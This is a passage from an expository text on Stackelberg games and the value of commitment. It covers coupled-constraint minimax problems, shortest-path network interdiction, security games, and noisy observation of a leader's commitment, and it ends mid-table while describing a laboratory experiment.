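A coupling constraint can make a simple game hard to solve. In an example from Tsaknakis and colleagues, with the sign flipped, the leader's payoff is −x² + xy/2 + 4y². She picks x from 0 to 1, and the constraint forces the follower to answer with y = x/2. The payoff is concave in x and convex in y, so the game would be easy without the constraint. But substituting y = x/2 gives m(x) = x²/4, which is convex, so her best choice lies at one end of the range.

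If the leader picks a single number, she only has to compare the two ends of its range. If she picks 50 numbers from 0 to 1, she may have to compare the corners of a 50-dimensional cube, which has more than 10<sup>15</sup> corners. Tsaknakis and colleagues use games of this form to prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even with linear constraints and strong curvature for both players.

Much of the recent work therefore has a more modest goal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALDER*, look for points that nearly satisfy the first-order conditions, meaning that

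- neither player can gain at more than a tiny rate by a small move, with the multipliers counted,
- the pair nearly satisfies the constraints,
- a constraint with a multiplier well above 0 has almost no slack.

The single-loop method needs about 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations, or 1/ε<sup>3.5</sup> if the payoff is strongly curved in the follower's choice. For ε = 0.01, that means 10⁸ or 10⁷ evaluations, ignoring constant factors. The best earlier methods needed more evaluations by a logarithmic factor and had to solve a smaller problem in each round.

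A point can satisfy these conditions without being the leader's best move, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. In the game with the limit of 1, x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy all of them exactly with λ = 0, but the leader gets only 1 there instead of 5/4.

*First-Order Methods for Solving Convex (Strongly) Concave Minimax Problems with Functional Constraints* (2026) notes that such problems have been studied much less than games without these constraints. Two other papers deal with players who have only noisy estimates of the slopes. *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (2026) covers nonlinear constraints. Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald (2024), in *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, cover games played over many stages. In their experiments, one player tried to reach a target while avoiding the other,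 and Stackelberg strategies were safer and reached the target more reliably than Nash strategies.

### Blocking a network

In a network interdiction game, the leader blocks parts of a network, and the follower sees the blocks and uses what remains. Suppose three separate routes of length 2, 5 and 6 connect the follower's start to his destination. The leader may block one route, and she wants his trip to be as long as possible, while he wants it to be as short as possible. If she blocks the route of length 2, he travels 5. If she blocks either of the others, he travels 2. So she blocks the shortest route and gets a payoff of 5.

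If he sets out first and she can't block a route he is already using, he takes the shortest one and she gets 2, so she gains 3 by moving first. Both payoffs occur in generalized Nash equilibria. She gets 2 when he uses the shortest route while she blocks another, and 5 when she blocks the shortest route and he uses the route of length 5.

Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction*, also allow for attacks that lengthen a road without destroying it. Road a has length c<sub>a</sub>, and an attack adds a delay d<sub>a</sub>. If x<sub>a</sub> is 1 for an attacked road and 0 otherwise, and y<sub>a</sub> is 1 for a road the follower uses, the game is

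max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> (c<sub>a</sub> + d<sub>a</sub>x<sub>a</sub>) y<sub>a</sub>,

where x must stay within a budget and y must form a route.

The delay now appears in the payoff, and the follower may use any road he likes. With a delay of 10 on each route, the example becomes an ordinary matrix game:

| | Route of 2 | Route of 5 | Route of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the route of 2 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
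| Attack the route of 5 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Attack the route of 6 | 2 | 5 | 16 |

She still gets 5 by moving first. But if he goes first, she can now attack the route he has chosen, so the best he can do is 12. The two models therefore give different values only when he moves first. The usual inequality holds only in the model without a coupling constraint.

### Turning two levels into one

The leader's problem is awkward to give to a solver because it contains the follower's problem. When the follower is choosing a shortest route, linear-programming duality removes this inner problem. In the dual, each road acts like a string as long as the road, and each junction like a knot. If you hold the starting knot and pull the destination knot away until some strings go tight, the distance between the two knots is the length of the shortest route.

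In algebra, each junction i gets a number π<sub>i</sub>, called its potential, with 0 at the start. The numbers at the two ends of a road from i to j must satisfy π<sub>j</sub> − π<sub>i</sub> ≤ c<sub>a</sub> + d<sub>a</sub>x<sub>a</sub>. The largest possible potential at the destination equals the length of the shortest route. The follower's minimum has thus become a maximum, and the leader is maximising already, so she can choose the attacks and the potentials together. For the three routes with a delay of d, she solves this program:

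- maximise π
- subject to π ≤ 2 + d·x<sub>1</sub>, π ≤ 5 + d·x<sub>2</sub> and π ≤ 6 + d·x<sub>3</sub>,
- with x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> ≤ 1 and each x either 0 or 1.

The solution is x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and π = 5. The problem is a mixed-integer program because only some of its unknowns must be whole numbers.

Solvers usually begin such a program by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which gives an upper bound. With d = 10, the three limits are equal when π = 23/3, so the bound is well above the true answer of 5. She could also get 23/3 on average by committing to a random attack and hiding the draw, because the program that allows fractions is the maximin program of the matrix game. With d = 3, just enough to make the shortest route as long as the next one, the bound is exactly 5. Unnecessarily long delays therefore make the program harder to solve.

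The bound can be loose even when the leader's options and the follower's routes are each described perfectly. *Valid Inequalities for Bilevel 0-1 Shortest-Path Problems* (2026) finds that such descriptions can still allow fractional solutions that are not averages of real solutions, and proves that describing the leader's choices and the potentials jointly removes them.

If the leader can lengthen roads by any amount, fractional values are allowed. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) credits Fulkerson and Harding (1977) with solving this case using network flows. Their solution makes several routes tie for shortest. In the example, a leader with 5 units of length to add puts 4 on the shortest route and 1 on the next, and all three routes then have length 6.

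### Large networks

With whole-number costs and a small fixed budget, the leader can try every permitted set of blocks. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) observes that this takes polynomial time for any fixed budget, even if the follower has several pairs of places to connect. But the number of sets grows quickly with the budget. A network of 1,000 roads has about 166 million sets of three roads and more than 10<sup>23</sup> sets of ten. When the budget isn't fixed, the problem is NP-hard, even if no permitted set of blocks can cut the follower off from his destination.

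Israeli and Wood avoid most of these sets by decomposition, a form of constraint generation that adds the follower's routes one at a time. They also add constraints that may rule out some optimal plans, but can rule out all of them only if the solver has already found one. Their decomposition methods were orders of magnitude faster than solving the one-level program directly.

Miller et al. (2021) tested a related attack on real and synthetic networks. Their attacker tries to force traffic onto a particular route by removing roads, at the lowest total cost, until that route is the shortest. In the three-route example, she must remove the other two routes to force the follower onto the route of length 6. In general, every route shorter than the target must lose at least one road. This makes the attack a set-cover problem, which means finding the lowest-cost collection of items that covers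 a whole list.

The PATHATTACK algorithm generates the shorter routes only as it needs them. In 99% of the experiments, it considered at most 5% as many routes as there were roads, for example no more than 5,000 routes in a network of 100,000 roads. A linear program that ignored the whole-number requirement gave the optimal attack in over 98% of cases.

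## How commitment helps when interests are not fully opposed

In the previous section, the leader could gain by taking options away from the follower. If the payoffs don't add up to zero, she can gain while he keeps all his options, because his best reply is not always the one that hurts her most. She can choose a commitment that steers him toward a reply she likes.

### Two firms

In Stackelberg's market, two firms sell the same good. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and neither firm has costs. If the leader produces x and the follower produces y, the leader earns x(12 − x − y) and the follower earns y(12 − x − y). The follower's profit is highest at y = 6 − x/2, so it produces half a unit less for every unit the leader adds.

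If both firms choose their outputs at the same time, each output must be a best response to the other in equilibrium, which happens only when both firms produce 4. If one firm leads, it can substitute the follower's best response into its own profit, which becomes x(6 − x/2), where x is the leader's output. This profit is largest at x = 6, and the follower then produces 3.

| Timing | Her output | His output | Price | Her profit | His profit |
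|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| She leads | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

Her gain comes from his response to her output. Suppose both produce 4 and she raises her output slightly. If his output stayed fixed, her profit would barely change, because 4 is already her best response. But he cuts his output by half of what she adds. Each unit he cuts raises the price by 1 on the 4 units she sells, so her profit rises at a rate of 2 per unit she adds. In a zero-sum game with a smooth payoff, this effect disappears because his reply already minimizes her payoff, so a small shift in that reply makes almost no difference to her.

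The leader must still be unable to change her output. Once the follower has settled on 3, she would rather produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, and a follower who expected this would produce more than 3.

The follower does worse here than in simultaneous play, but not in every market. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) studies symmetric games with a single symmetric equilibrium, in which the payoff of a firm that always best-responds either steadily rises or steadily falls as its rival's choice increases. In these games, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than he would in simultaneous play.

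In price competition, the follower can earn more than the leader. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 12 units minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 12 and earn 144. If one moves first, the leader charges 18 and earns 162, while the follower charges 15 and earns 225. Both earn more than in simultaneous play, but each would rather go second.

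### Committing to a worse action

Conitzer uses a two-by-two game in which the leader gains by committing to an action she would never choose in simultaneous play. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down in either column. In simultaneous play she therefore plays Up, the follower's best response is Left, and both get 1. If she commits to Down, he prefers Right, and she gets 2 while he still gets 1.

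She can do even better by mixing. If she plays Down with probability d, his expected payoff is d from Right and 1 − d from Left, so he plays Right whenever d is above 1/2. Her payoff against Right is 3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d, so she wants the lowest d at which he still plays Right. With d = 0.51 she gets 2.49, and at d = 1/2 she gets 2.5 if he breaks the tie in her favor. This time part of her gain comes at his expense, since his payoff falls to about 0.5.

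In a zero-sum game, a leader would never put probability on a row like Down, because moving that probability to Up would raise her payoff whichever column the follower picks. In this game, Down helps her only because it changes the follower's reply. The maximin program does not account for that change, so its solution is Up, which guarantees her 1.

### The same inspections with a different result

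A player can gain by leading even if their strategy doesn't change. Von Stengel and Zamir illustrate this with an inspection game in which a software vendor leads and can check whether a customer is complying with a license.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

If she inspects with probability p, he expects 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p from cheating and 0 from complying, so he is indifferent at p = 1/10.

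In simultaneous play, if he always complied, she would have no reason to inspect, and he would then do better by cheating. In equilibrium, she inspects a tenth of the time and he cheats a fifth of the time. His rate of cheating makes her indifferent too, since she loses 2 on average whether or not she inspects.

As leader, she again inspects a tenth of the time, but now he complies and she loses only 0.1, her average loss from inspecting. If she doesn't want to rely on him to break the tie in her favor, she can inspect 11% of the time, which makes complying strictly better for him and raises her loss to 0.11.

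The customer gets 0 whether or not the inspector commits, so her gain of 1.9 doesn't reduce his payoff. In simultaneous play, she is willing to inspect only because he sometimes cheats. Once she is committed, she doesn't need that incentive, so he no longer has to cheat. In the zero-sum game with rows (4, 0) and (1, 3), the column player also has to mix only when the row player isn't committed, but the row player gains nothing when he stops mixing.

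### Leading with a mixed strategy never hurts

These examples follow a general rule, the main result of *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010). In a finite two-player game where the leader may commit to a mixed strategy, her highest possible payoff from leading is at least her highest Nash equilibrium payoff in the simultaneous game, and her lowest is at least her lowest Nash payoff. The rule covers both the highest and lowest payoffs because both games can have several equilibria.

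The leader can get at least as much by committing as in any Nash equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in her favor. Let (x, y) be a Nash equilibrium, and suppose she commits to x. Every column he uses in y is a best response to x, and her equilibrium payoff is a weighted average of her payoffs from those columns. At least one of them gives her that average or more, so the column he picks does too.

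The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a cell of the payoff matrix and privately tells each player which action to play, and neither player can gain by ignoring the advice. Conitzer and Korzhyk's single program for the best commitment requires only that the follower be willing to take the advice. Every correlated equilibrium meets that requirement, so none can give the leader more than the program's optimum.

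The lowest payoffs need more care, because the follower may break ties against her. Most ties are easy to escape. She can shift her probabilities slightly to a mixture where he strictly prefers the column she wants. The exception is a set of columns that pay him the same in every row, since no shift can separate them. The proof can go as follows:

1. Drop every column that is at best tied with different columns and never strictly ahead of them. Treat each set of identical columns as one column, in which he always plays whatever is worst for her.
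2. This reduced game has an equilibrium. By the minimax theorem, he can mix within each set so that her strategy is also a best response in the original game. The result is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.
3. Her payoff in it is an average over his sets of columns, so one set gives her at least that much. By leading with a mixture close to her equilibrium one, she can make him strictly prefer that set and get at least the equilibrium payoff, or as close to it as she likes.

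The rule requires that the leader be able to commit to a mixed strategy. The section on backward induction included a game with ties, whose rows were (2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), (1, 0). A leader who had to pick a single row in that game got 1, while the only pure equilibrium gave her 2. If she can instead commit to playing Top 99% of the time, the follower strictly prefers Left and she gets 1.99.

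In a zero-sum game, the rule holds with equality, because both timings give the leader the value of the game. Equality can also occur in other games. For example, if one column is strictly best for the follower whatever the leader does, he plays it under either timing, so her commitment cannot change his choice.

Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. For example, the burglar does worse by leading when he faces two guards who have no shared coin.

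### How much she can gain

Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) measure the value of commitment by dividing the leader's payoff with commitment by her payoff without it. In Conitzer's game this ratio is 2 for a pure commitment and 2.5 for a mixed one. It has no upper limit, even with only two rows and two columns. One of the examples in Letchford (2013), *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, looks like this when its small parameter is 0.01:

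| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

In simultaneous play, the leader plays Up, the follower plays Left, and she gets 0.01. If she commits to Down, she gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much, and shrinking the parameter makes this ratio arbitrarily large. Committing to a mixed strategy can also be worth far more than committing to a single row. If we change the 0.99 to 0.02, a pure commitment gets her at most 0.02, but committing to play Down slightly more than half the time gets her almost 0.51.

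The ratio can exaggerate the gain, though. Adding 1 to all of her payoffs changes nobody's choices but lowers the ratio from 99 to less than 2. The difference between the two payoffs stays the same, and here it is also large. She gains 0.98 in a game where her payoffs run from 0 to 1.

In some kinds of games, the gain from commitment is limited. Letchford considers n drivers who each choose a route through a network, where the cost of using a road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. Let c be a driver's cost when she has the network to herself. If she takes the same route when the others are present, each road on it carries at most n drivers, so she can always keep her cost to at most nc. Commitment cannot bring her cost below c, so it can reduce her cost by a factor of at most n. Letchford proves that no smaller limit holds for all such games.

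Liu, Ni and colleagues, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, study two players who divide fixed budgets among several battlefields. Each player wins a share of a battlefield equal to their share of the spending there. If both value the battlefields identically, one player's gain is the other's loss, and since the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, the leader gains nothing by committing first. If their values differ, the leader's payoff can be any number of times her Nash equilibrium payoff. The Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide at one particular ratio of the budgets. In some games where the leader's budget is larger than this relative to the follower's, both players do better than in simultaneous play.

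### Guards and attackers

The museum and the burglar may also value the paintings differently. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) analyzes this situation. A defender covers some targets with a limited number of guards, and an attacker picks one target. Each player has one payoff for an attack on a covered target and another for an attack on an uncovered one. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game doesn't have to be zero-sum.

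In simultaneous play, the defender behaves as if the game were zero-sum, even though the players' interests are not fully opposed. Her Nash strategies are exactly those that hold the attacker to the lowest payoff she can force on him. When she compares two ways of placing her guards, each target matters only through the probability of an attack there multiplied by how much covering it helps her. If her payoffs are replaced with the negatives of his, and his attack probabilities are rescaled so that these products keep their proportions, she ranks every placement as before. His best responses also stay the same, because his payoffs haven't changed. Each equilibrium of the original game therefore matches an equilibrium of this zero-sum game with the same defender strategy.

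Korzhyk and colleagues then prove that the defender's best commitments are also Nash strategies, provided that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it. Suppose her best commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum she can hold him to. She could instead start from a placement that holds him to that minimum, then remove just enough coverage from the targets he liked best under the original commitment to make him slightly prefer them to the rest. Those targets would still be better covered than under the original commitment, so she would do better whichever of them he attacked.

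Payoffs can differ even when the strategy is the same. In another of Letchford's examples, also with a parameter of 0.01, the defender has one guard for two targets.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 0.01, 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| Guard 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In simultaneous play, the defender guards each target half the time, the attacker attacks target 1 about 98% of the time, and the defender's expected payoff is about 0.02. If she commits to guarding target 1 just over half the time, he attacks target 2 and her expected payoff rises to almost 0.75.

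The result can fail if guards have to cover targets in fixed groups, such as when an air marshal must fly out and back. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard covers either both targets 1 and 2 or both targets 3 and 4. The attacker cares only about targets 1 and 2.

| | Defender: covered / uncovered | Attacker: covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |

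The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If she covers the first pair with probability p, he expects 5 − 3p from target 1 and 4 − p from target 2, so he chooses target 1 only if p is at most 1/2. Her best commitment is to send the guard to the two worthless targets half the time, which gives her 9.5. In simultaneous play she can't influence his choice, so she always covers the first pair. He attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

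If the guard could skip target 1, she would commit to covering target 2 all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time. This would give her a payoff of about 9.67, and it is also a Nash strategy.

Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the best commitment is also a Nash strategy by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack and guards who covered fixed groups of two or three targets, it was generally a Nash strategy in more than 94% of games. The exceptions disappeared as the number of available groups grew. With two or three attacks at once, the best commitment often wasn't a Nash strategy, even when each guard covered a single target.

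One reason commitment helps is that a defender may badly want to keep an attacker away from a target that she can do little to protect once he attacks it. In one such game, the defender commits to covering this target two thirds of the time, so the attacker sends both of his attacks elsewhere and she loses 5. In simultaneous play, she leaves it uncovered because a guard does more good at the other targets. The attacker always hits it, and she loses 12.5.

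Police at Los Angeles International Airport have a system called ARMOR that schedules road checkpoints and dog patrols as a leader's mixed strategy. Each checkpoint or patrol covers one target, so ARMOR's strategies are also Nash strategies against a single attack. The police can therefore use the system without knowing whether an attacker has watched them, assuming that an attacker who hasn't watched plays an equilibrium strategy. The system went into use in 2007, and Letchford still listed it as in use in 2013. This is evidence that the police found the schedules workable, but not that the schedules prevented attacks, which are so rare at any one airport that a count of them could hardly show an effect.

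### The follower's ties

Bulinski and colleagues call a leader's best commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that gives the leader less than the one she expects. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, with probability one there is a single best commitment, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. In zero-sum games, best commitments are always stable.

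The best commitment lies at a corner of the region of the leader's mixtures where one column is the follower's best response. If that corner isn't a pure strategy, it must lie on the border with another column's region, where the follower is indifferent between the two columns. With random payoffs, the two columns almost never give the leader the same amount.

The examples above show this. If the follower in Conitzer's game plays Left at d = 1/2, the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. If the customer cheats when the vendor inspects a tenth of the time, the vendor loses 9.6 instead of 0.1.

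As the vendor's 11% inspection rate showed, a leader can usually move away from the tie with little loss. But near the tie, the follower loses very little by choosing a wrong reply. At 11%, the customer loses only 1 on average by cheating, while the vendor loses more than 9 when he does. If she inspects 20% of the time, he loses 10 on average by cheating, and she loses 0.2 on average if he complies. In a zero-sum game, she would not need this margin.

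Finding the leader's best commitment is harder with several followers. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, consider followers who see the leader's mixed strategy and then play a pure Nash equilibrium among themselves. If they play the equilibrium she likes best, a computer can find her best commitment in polynomial time. If they play the one she likes least, the problem is NP-hard even with two followers. With three or more, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any polynomial factor of the best, unless P = NP.

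### The follower's payoffs

In a zero-sum game, the leader can work out the follower's payoffs from her own. In other games, she needs to know his payoffs to predict his reply, and a small error can greatly reduce her own payoff. If the customer loses 80 when caught instead of 90, the vendor has to inspect at least a ninth of the time to deter him, and he cheats if she inspects only a tenth of the time. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, she can still choose the strategy with the best guarantee, but in this game that means always inspecting, which guarantees only that she loses no more than 6.

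Korzhyk and colleagues point out that commitment makes the follower's task easier. He only has to see the leader's mixed strategy and compare his own payoffs, whereas in simultaneous play he would also have to know her payoffs.

A leader who faces many followers in turn can try to learn how they respond. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a leader who commits to a new mixture in each of T rounds. Each time, she faces a follower of a randomly drawn type, which determines his payoffs. At first she doesn't know the types' payoffs or how common each type is. Her regret is her total loss compared with using the best commitment in every round.

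If the leader sees only which action each follower takes, learning can be impractical. Bollini and colleagues construct a large family of games with a fixed number of actions and types. In each game, the leader earns something only if her mixture falls in one small region. Outside that region, the followers reply the same way in every game, so their replies don't help her find it. If each payoff takes L bits to write down, her regret can reach the order of 2<sup>2L</sup>. For 32-bit numbers, this is 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

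If she also learns each follower's type after the round, her regret grows only about as fast as √T, so her average loss per round shrinks toward zero. The algorithm works in stages, each with an error tolerance ε:

1. Estimate how common each type is, using about 1/ε² rounds, and set aside types rarer than about ε.
2. For each remaining type, learn which mixtures lead to which reply.
3. Keep only the mixtures that could be within about ε of the best, halve ε and start again.

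The regret bound still grows exponentially with the number of actions the leader has. No algorithm can avoid this, even with a single type of follower.

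## How much the follower sees

In the game with rows (4, 0) and (1, 3), a leader who commits to the right probabilities gets 2 on average if the follower can't see which row she draws. If he sees every draw, the same probabilities give her only 2/3, and she does better by committing to the bottom row, which gives her 1. Many real followers know the probabilities and also get partial information about the draw. A burglar, for example, may know how often each guard round occurs and have a blurred camera view of tonight's.

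### A noisy look at the draw

Sun, Perlaza and Jean-Marie (2022), in *2× 2 Zero-Sum Games with Commitments and Noisy Observations*, analyze this case for games with two rows and two columns. Their leader minimizes, but the results carry over to a leader who maximizes. The game has three steps:

1. The leader announces the probabilities of her rows and can't change them afterward.
2. She draws a row, and the follower gets a report of the draw that may be wrong. He knows how often each error occurs.
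3. He picks a column.

The leader's payoff is at most the value of simultaneous play, because the follower can ignore the report. It is at least what she gets by openly committing to her best row, because she can still announce that row for certain, and he then learns nothing new from the report.

Sun and colleagues also work out when she reaches each end. She gets the full simultaneous value in exactly two cases:

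- The matrix has a saddle point, so that the two ends are the same number.
- The report is unrelated to the draw.

The leader gets only the pure-commitment value if the report identifies her row with certainty. A report that is always wrong also identifies her row, since the follower can reverse it.

### The four-cell game with unreliable reports

Suppose the leader draws Top with probability p, and the report is wrong with probability e, whichever row she draws, where e is at most 1/2. The follower sees a report of "Top" if she drew Top and the report is right, which has probability p(1 − e), or if she drew Bottom and the report is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)e. He then compares his two columns using these weights.

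| Report | Contribution of Left to his loss | Contribution of Right to his loss | He prefers Left if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top" | 4p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e | 3(1 − p)e | p < e/(2 − e) |
| "Bottom" | 4pe + (1 − p)(1 − e) | 3(1 − p)(1 − e) | p < (1 − e)/(1 + e) |

The first threshold is below the second unless e = 1/2, when both are 1/3. That leaves three ranges for p.

- Up to e/(2 − e), he plays Left after either report, and she gets 1 + 3p.
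- Between the thresholds, he plays Right after "Top" and Left after "Bottom". Adding the two losses gives her 1 + 2e − (1 − 2e)p.
- Above (1 − e)/(1 + e), he plays Right after either report, and she gets 3 − 3p.

Her payoff rises with p in the first range and doesn't rise in the other two, so she chooses p = e/(2 − e). Her payoff is then

1 + 3e/(2 − e) = 2(1 + e)/(2 − e).

| Error rate e | Her best probability of Top | Her payoff | Payoff if she plays Top 1/3 of the time |
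|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1/19 | 22/19 ≈ 1.16 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 1/7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |

The mixture that is best under a hidden draw does better than Bottom only when the report is wrong more than one time in eight, so with e = 0.1 it is worse than playing Bottom.

Sun and colleagues show that the follower should use the report to revise the announced probabilities, then best-respond to the revised ones. In the four-cell game, he is indifferent when he thinks Top has a probability of 1/3. With e = 0.1, the leader plays Top so rarely that two thirds of "Top" reports are false, which makes the follower indifferent after hearing one. Sun and colleagues prove that in any two-by-two game without a saddle point, the best commitment makes the follower indifferent after one of the two reports.

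The kind of error matters too. Suppose the report is always right when she draws Bottom, but misses Top a tenth of the time. A report of "Top" then proves that she drew Top, so he answers with Right. Playing Top brings her 4 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.4, so she does better with Bottom and gets 1 despite the noise. She gains from the noise only if the report misses Top more than a quarter of the time. If the report instead errs only when she draws Bottom, again a tenth of the time, she gets 1.14. Nearly all of her gain from noise therefore comes from false alarms, which let her occasionally play Top without the report proving it.

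*Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (Athanasakos and Perlaza, 2024) extends the model to any finite number of rows and columns, and to numerical reports with continuous noise, such as sensor readings. The same two bounds hold. When every reading is possible after every row, the follower can never be certain which row was drawn. Under mild conditions, the readings that would make him indifferent between columns have probability zero.

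### Why the announcement doesn't matter

The follower in this model has two pieces of information, the announced probabilities and the report. Only the report is worth anything to him. To see why, treat each of his plans for answering the reports as a column, as in the sequential game. With e = 0.1, the average payoffs are

| | Always Left | Copy | Reverse | Always Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
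| Bottom | 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

Under "copy" he plays Left after "Top" and Right after "Bottom", and under "reverse" he does the opposite. This is a finite zero-sum game, so by the minimax theorem it has the same value whether or not she reveals her mixture first. She guarantees 22/19 by playing Top with probability 1/19. A follower who hasn't been told her mixture can hold her to 22/19 by playing Always Left with probability 4/19 and reverse with probability 15/19, since both rows then give her 22/19. The same argument works for any finite matrix and any finite set of reports, as long as both players know the error rates.

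For a general e, he plays Always Left with probability (1 − 2e)/(4 − 2e), which approaches 1/4 as the errors disappear. In the limit, he answers a clearly visible Top with Left a quarter of the time. This mixed plan is the most extreme of the faulty plans that backward induction ruled out in the game with pure commitment, although it still formed a Nash equilibrium there. With a little noise and no announcement, the plan is no longer a mistake, because a report of Top might be false.

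### Bagwell's claim and the replies to it

The leader's payoff in the four-cell game rises smoothly from 1 to 2 as the reports get worse. But Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that in games like Stackelberg's market, where the leader gains by committing, even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example numerically. Reading the choices as output levels, with the leader's payoff first, the game is

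| | Small | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Normal | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

In simultaneous play, Normal is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both choose Normal and she gets 4. If she visibly commits to Big, he answers with Small and she gets 5.

Now suppose his report is wrong 1% of the time and neither player randomizes. If the follower is sure that she chose Big, he will treat a report of "Normal" as an error and play Small anyway. But then she can switch to Normal without affecting his reply and get 6. So Big can't be part of a pure-strategy equilibrium. In general, if the follower has a single best response to every action, the pure equilibria of the noisy game are the same as those of simultaneous play, however small the noise.

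Van Damme and Hurkens's reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), shows that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. His game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. Turocy computes three equilibria at 99% accuracy. The payoffs below follow from the leader's and follower's indifference conditions.

| Equilibrium | Leader plays Big | Small after "Big" | Small after "Normal" | Leader's payoff |
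|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | never | 4 |
| Low commitment | 1% | 51% | never | 4.01 |
| High commitment | 99% | always | 49% | 4.99 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, the leader occasionally plays Normal, so a report of "Normal" is as likely to be true as false. The follower can then reasonably react to the report, which removes the leader's incentive to play Normal more often. The equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time.

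Van Damme and Hurkens also propose a theory for choosing among equilibria, and it selects this one. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extend the result to games with several leaders and followers. They prove that, for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game is the limit of equilibrium outcomes as the noise vanishes. Bagwell's argument is correct for pure strategies, but his broader conclusion holds only if there is a reason to expect players to settle on the pure equilibrium.

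With continuous quantities, the range of possible errors matters. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) considers two firms, where the follower sees a report of the leader's output that is always within a limited distance of the true figure. If the report is farther than that from the expected output, error alone can't explain it, so the follower must respond as if the leader's output were close to the reported figure.

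Zero-sum games have no such jump. An error rate of e changes each entry in the four-cell table of plans by at most 4e. The guaranteed payoff of every mixture therefore changes by at most 4e, and so does the value, which is the best of these guarantees. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the leader this value, so there is no second equilibrium with a different payoff. Bagwell's result about pure strategies still applies to the four-cell game, but only trivially, because neither the noisy version nor simultaneous play has a pure equilibrium.

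### When looking costs money

Besides noise, a cost of observation can limit what the follower sees. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games a small cost of observing the leader's action is enough to reduce payoffs to what they would be if the action were hidden. In a pure equilibrium, a follower who is sure what the leader did has no reason to pay to check, and the leader knows this. As with noise, the result depends on assumptions about the players. Commitment regains its value if they occasionally make mistakes and make costly ones less often.

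Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover in a contest choose how precise a signal of the first mover's action to buy. The contest has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and in this equilibrium the first mover earns more than when the second mover sees the action for free.

In a zero-sum game, the leader benefits if the follower has to pay to see her draw. Suppose the follower in the four-cell game knows the leader's probabilities and can pay an outsider a fee c to see the draw. If he looks, he plays Right against Top and Left against Bottom, and loses 1 − p plus the fee. If he doesn't look and p is at most 1/3, he plays Left and loses 1 + 3p. He therefore looks only if 4p is more than c. The leader sets p just below c/4 so that he doesn't look, and gets almost 1 + 3c/4. With a fee of 0.4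 she gets nearly 1.3, and with a fee of 4/3 she can use her hidden-draw mixture and get 2.

### An experiment

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They used a game with the same structure as his example and paid the students according to their choices. The leader wrote her choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip that determined whether the experimenters wrote her real choice or a false one on the outside. The follower read the outside, chose, and only then opened the envelope. No one played the same opponent twice.

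| Session | Leaders | Chose to commit in round 1 | Chose to commit in the last round |
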